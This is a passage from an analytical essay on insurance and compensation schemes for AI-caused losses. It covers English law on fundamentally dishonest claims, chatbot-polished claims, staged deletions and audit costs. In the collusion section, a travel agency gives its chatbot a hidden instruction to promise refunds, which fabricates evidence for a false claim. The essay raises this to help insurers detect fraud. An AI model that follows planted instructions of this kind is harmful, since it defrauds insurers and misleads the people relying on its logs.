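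Courts used to treat injury claims against someone else more leniently. *A shady business* (Brace, 2012) describes a man named Summers who broke bones in his hand and leg at work in 2003 and claimed £838,616. Secret filming showed that he had grossly exaggerated his disability. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Summers v Fairclough Homes Limited*, he also misled his doctors into performing an operation he didn't need. The courts still let him keep about £88,700 for the genuine injury.

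In 2015 Parliament required courts to dismiss an injury claim entirely, including the genuine part, if the claimant has been "fundamentally dishonest", unless this would cause substantial injustice. The law covers mental injuries, so it would apply to someone who had a real breakdown after using a chatbot and lied about losing a job because of it. The injustice exception gives judges some room to avoid a very harsh result, which they don't have under the insurance rule.

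Neither rule automatically applies to a settlement or public fund, so the fund would have to write its own. If most of its claimants are ill, frightened or without a lawyer, full forfeiture would be too severe unless the fund first let them correct their claims.

### When a chatbot improves a true claim

In the ship case, the majority held that a customer who lies to support a valid claim doesn't forfeit it, because the lie gains them nothing that the insurer didn't already owe. Lord Mance disagreed, arguing that insurers settle most claims without a trial, so a lie matters if it affects the decision to settle, even if a court later finds the lie was unnecessary.

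Lord Mance was right about how claims work in practice, since a forged log wastes an investigator's time and may keep the insurer from asking a question it should have asked. But losing €3.2 million is a very large penalty for wasted time. A scheme could instead deduct the cost of the extra investigation from the payment, which would discourage the lie without denying compensation for a genuine loss.

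The question has become more pressing now that people use chatbots to write their claims. In November 2026, Insurance Post's *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud* (2026) covered one insurer's concern about this. The next day the magazine's editor, Hughes (2026), argued in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* that insurers and technology providers have to act. Fallows (2026), in *AI is both the cause and solution to insurance fraud*, looked at what AI offers both insurers and fraudsters. Whether an honest claimant has become a fraudster in English law depends on what the chatbot changed and whether the claimant knew.

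| What the chatbot changed | Does the claimant forfeit the claim? |
|---|---|
| The spelling, order and tone, but none of the facts | No, because nothing is false |
| It wrote a fake log of a deletion that really happened | No, unless the policy says otherwise |
| It made £300 of damage look like £900, and the claimant asked for £900 | Yes, including the genuine £300 |
| It added a £2,000 laptop to the list of losses, and the claimant noticed but left it in | Yes, including everything else on the list |

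The Supreme Court discussed an Australian case from 1982 in which a policyholder, after a real burglary, damaged the door and lock further before photographing them. The Australian court held that the insurer still had to pay because the break-in was real and the claim was valid. Someone who uses an AI tool to make a real crack more visible in a photo is in much the same position, as long as they don't claim for a bigger crack.

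A claimant who never notices what the chatbot added hasn't knowingly lied. But the law can treat a reckless statement as fraud, so it's risky to sign a chatbot's version without reading it. Someone who discovers the mistake later has to correct it. Lord Hughes gave the example of a customer who honestly reports jewellery as stolen, then finds it in a drawer but carries on with the claim.

Insurance policies can be stricter than the general law. In the High Court case *Malhotra Leisure Limited v Aviva Insurance Limited* (2025), Aviva's policy let it refuse any claim "supported by a false statement". The judge read this narrowly, as covering only a lie that relates directly to the claim, that the customer meant to help it, and that could make a real difference to the outcome if the insurer believed it. The boiler firm's forged log would probably meet all three conditions. Many American policies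 also punish false statements that might have influenced the insurer, even if they turn out not to matter, though some states have changed this by statute.

A claim form could prevent many of these mistakes by showing the claimant each important fact separately, such as "the agent deleted 4,000 records", and asking whether it is true. It could also let people correct an answer without penalty until the scheme begins an audit. Asking whether they used AI would be much less useful, because dishonest claimants would deny it and the people who said yes would be honest ones who had used it to check their spelling.

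### Staged incidents

A firm that deliberately causes its own loss has no valid claim, but an insurer may find it very hard to prove that the loss was deliberate. In the Malhotra case, water from a loft tank flooded a Newcastle hotel in July 2020, while it was closed for the pandemic. Aviva accused the owner of causing the flood. For the tank to overflow by accident, a valve had to fail while two outlets were blocked. The manager who found the leak gave conflicting accounts, and the group's chairman admitted having been willing to mislead a bank over a different insurance policy. The court still rejected Aviva's accusations, almost five years after the flood.

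The insurer has to show that the firm probably caused the loss, and must also rule out any substantial, plausible explanation that the loss was an accident. The judge also said that owners don't generally destroy their own property, and that smaller acts of dishonesty don't prove that they did. These protections are sensible for honest firms, but they would make a staged AI incident especially hard to prove, because agents do delete databases by accident.

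The insurer also needs to preserve evidence before it suspects anything. In the hotel case, the investigators suspected nothing for the first two months, and nobody ever examined the valve. An AI insurer should ask for the logs on the first day of every large claim, so the request doesn't depend on whether the claims handler likes the customer.

Payment terms can help where proof is difficult. The judge noted that a motive is easier to see when an owner sinks a ship to collect its full agreed value than when an owner claims the cost of cleaning up and repairs. If the boiler firm's insurer pays only to restore the old records, the firm gains little by deleting them. It might still delete them to claim payment for lost customers, so the insurer should check that claim against the previous year's accounts.

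### When the company and the claimant work together

Suppose a small travel agency is insured against its chatbot's mistakes. A friend of the owner claims that the chatbot described an £8,000 holiday as refundable, and the agency confirms it. Air Canada's admission in Moffatt's case was convincing because the airline had to pay, but the agency loses only its excess, which the friend can repay from the insurance payout.

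The usual defences are weak here because the agency won't contest the claim and can supply a matching log. It could even give its chatbot a hidden instruction to promise refunds, so that the conversation really took place. The insurer would do better to get the log from the company that runs the model, since that log should include the hidden instruction and the date it first appeared. The insurer should also ask the hotel or airline whether the friend ever paid for a holiday.

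Making the agency bear part of each claim reduces the profit from fraud but doesn't remove it. If the agency bears 20% of an £8,000 claim, the pair still make £6,400, and they profit at any share below 100%. A higher premium after the claim could cost them more. If the premium rose by £3,000 a year for three years, the agency would pay an extra £9,000, more than the whole claim. But it could avoid the increase by closing or changing insurer, and an honest agency whose chatbot had made a mistake would pay the same increase.

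A larger share also gives an honest agency a reason to deny genuine mistakes, so the insurer shouldn't rely on the agency's admission or denial when it can get the records elsewhere.

### Who loses when a scheme pays a false claim

Like the agency, other organisations may have too little incentive to check claims if they bear only part of the loss from paying false ones. Suppose a £1,000 claim has a 40% chance of being false, and a £300 check would always reveal the truth. Checking would save the scheme £400 on average, which is more than the check costs. But if the organisation paying for the check bears only half the loss, as UK banks do with scam refunds, the £300 check would save it only £200 on average, so it would pay the claim without checking.

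| Who bears the cost of a false claim | Who has a reason to check | The risk for honest claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer | The insurer | It also saves money by refusing them |
| An AI company that refunds its own users | The company | It saves money by refusing them, and it controls the log |
| Other claimants on a fixed fund | Almost nobody, because each loses so little | Their payments shrink |
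| Taxpayers | Officials, if someone measures false payments | Officials may refuse too many people to meet a fraud target |

A good start is to move the cost to whoever can check the claim most cheaply. When an AI agent makes a purchase, that is usually the AI company, because it already has the log. But somebody then also has to make it expensive for the company to refuse valid claims.

A fund that hires a claims administrator could have an outside firm recheck 200 paid claims and 200 refused ones each year, and deduct money from the administrator's fee for each wrong payment or wrong refusal. If the fund deducted £500 for each wrongly paid claim and nothing for a wrongly refused one, the administrator would earn the most by refusing every doubtful claim. An insurer that loses an appeal could similarly owe the claimant interest and a fixed sum for the delay.

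### A £50 claim and a £50,000 claim

Suppose an AI company receives 10,000 claims a year from users who say that its shopping agent bought a £50 item they didn't ask for. If 500 are false, paying every claim would waste £25,000. Paying a person £10 to read each log would cost £100,000, four times the most it could save.

An automatic check could compare each claim with the user's instructions and the seller's record of returned goods. Suppose the check costs 5p a claim and flags 80% of the false claims and 2% of the honest ones. A person then reviews the 590 flagged claims and judges them all correctly. The automatic checks cost £500, the reviews cost £5,900 and the 100 false claims that slip through cost £5,000. The total is £11,400, less than half of what the company would lose by paying everyone.

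The company could also deter lying by requiring anyone it catches to go through a slower refund process in future. By the deterrence formula, a liar with an 80% chance of being caught expects to make about £10, so losing something worth £12.50 when caught would cancel that gain. The company could pay a person £2,000 to reread 200 paid claims chosen at random. If about 1% of paid claims were false, the reviewer would find around two. Finding ten would suggest that the automatic check was failing.

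An excess would be a bad idea here because, at £10 a claim, it would take £95,000 from the 9,500 honest users and only £1,000 from the 100 successful liars. The company should refund the full £50 to the card that paid for the item, ask for the item back, and limit how many quick refunds each account can have in a year.

Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims a year for £50,000 each, from firms that say an agent deleted their records. If eight are false, paying them all wastes £400,000. Auditing every claim at £3,000 each costs £300,000 and, if audits detect 90% of false claims, saves £360,000 on average. Auditing every claim also makes lying easier to deter. If the insurer audits only half the claims, lying remains worthwhile unless a firm expects to lose about £61,000 if caught. That figure falls to about £5,600 if the insurer audits them all, and a cancelled policy and a legal bill could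 easily cost a firm that much.

An honest firm can't wait two months for the audit without money, so the insurer should pay £10,000 early. If the insurer pays the firm in cash and can't recover the money from a liar, the loss needed to deter lying rises from £5,600 to about £15,600. If the insurer instead chooses and pays a staffing agency to re-enter the records, the loss needed falls to about £4,400, because a firm with intact records gets nothing useful from having them re-entered.

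| | £50 unwanted purchase | £50,000 deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A match with the company's own log, with no documents from the user | The host's deletion record, the agent maker's log and last year's accounts |
| Audit | Automatic check of every claim, human review of flagged ones and 200 random paid ones | Full audit of every claim before the final payment |
| Payment | Full refund to the original card, with no excess and a yearly limit on quick refunds | Early payment to a staffing agency, then the cost of restoring the old records and checked losses, less a £1,000 excess |
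| Penalty for lying | Slower refunds in future | Loss of the whole claim, repayment of any cash already received and cancellation of the policy |

These choices depend on good records. If the £50,000 claim were for a breakdown after months of talking to a chatbot, the provider's log could confirm the conversations but not the breakdown. The scheme could pay for treatment while it asked for the claimant's earlier medical records and an independent doctor's opinion. It could then decide on a cash payment. It should not deduct an excess from someone who never agreed to one.
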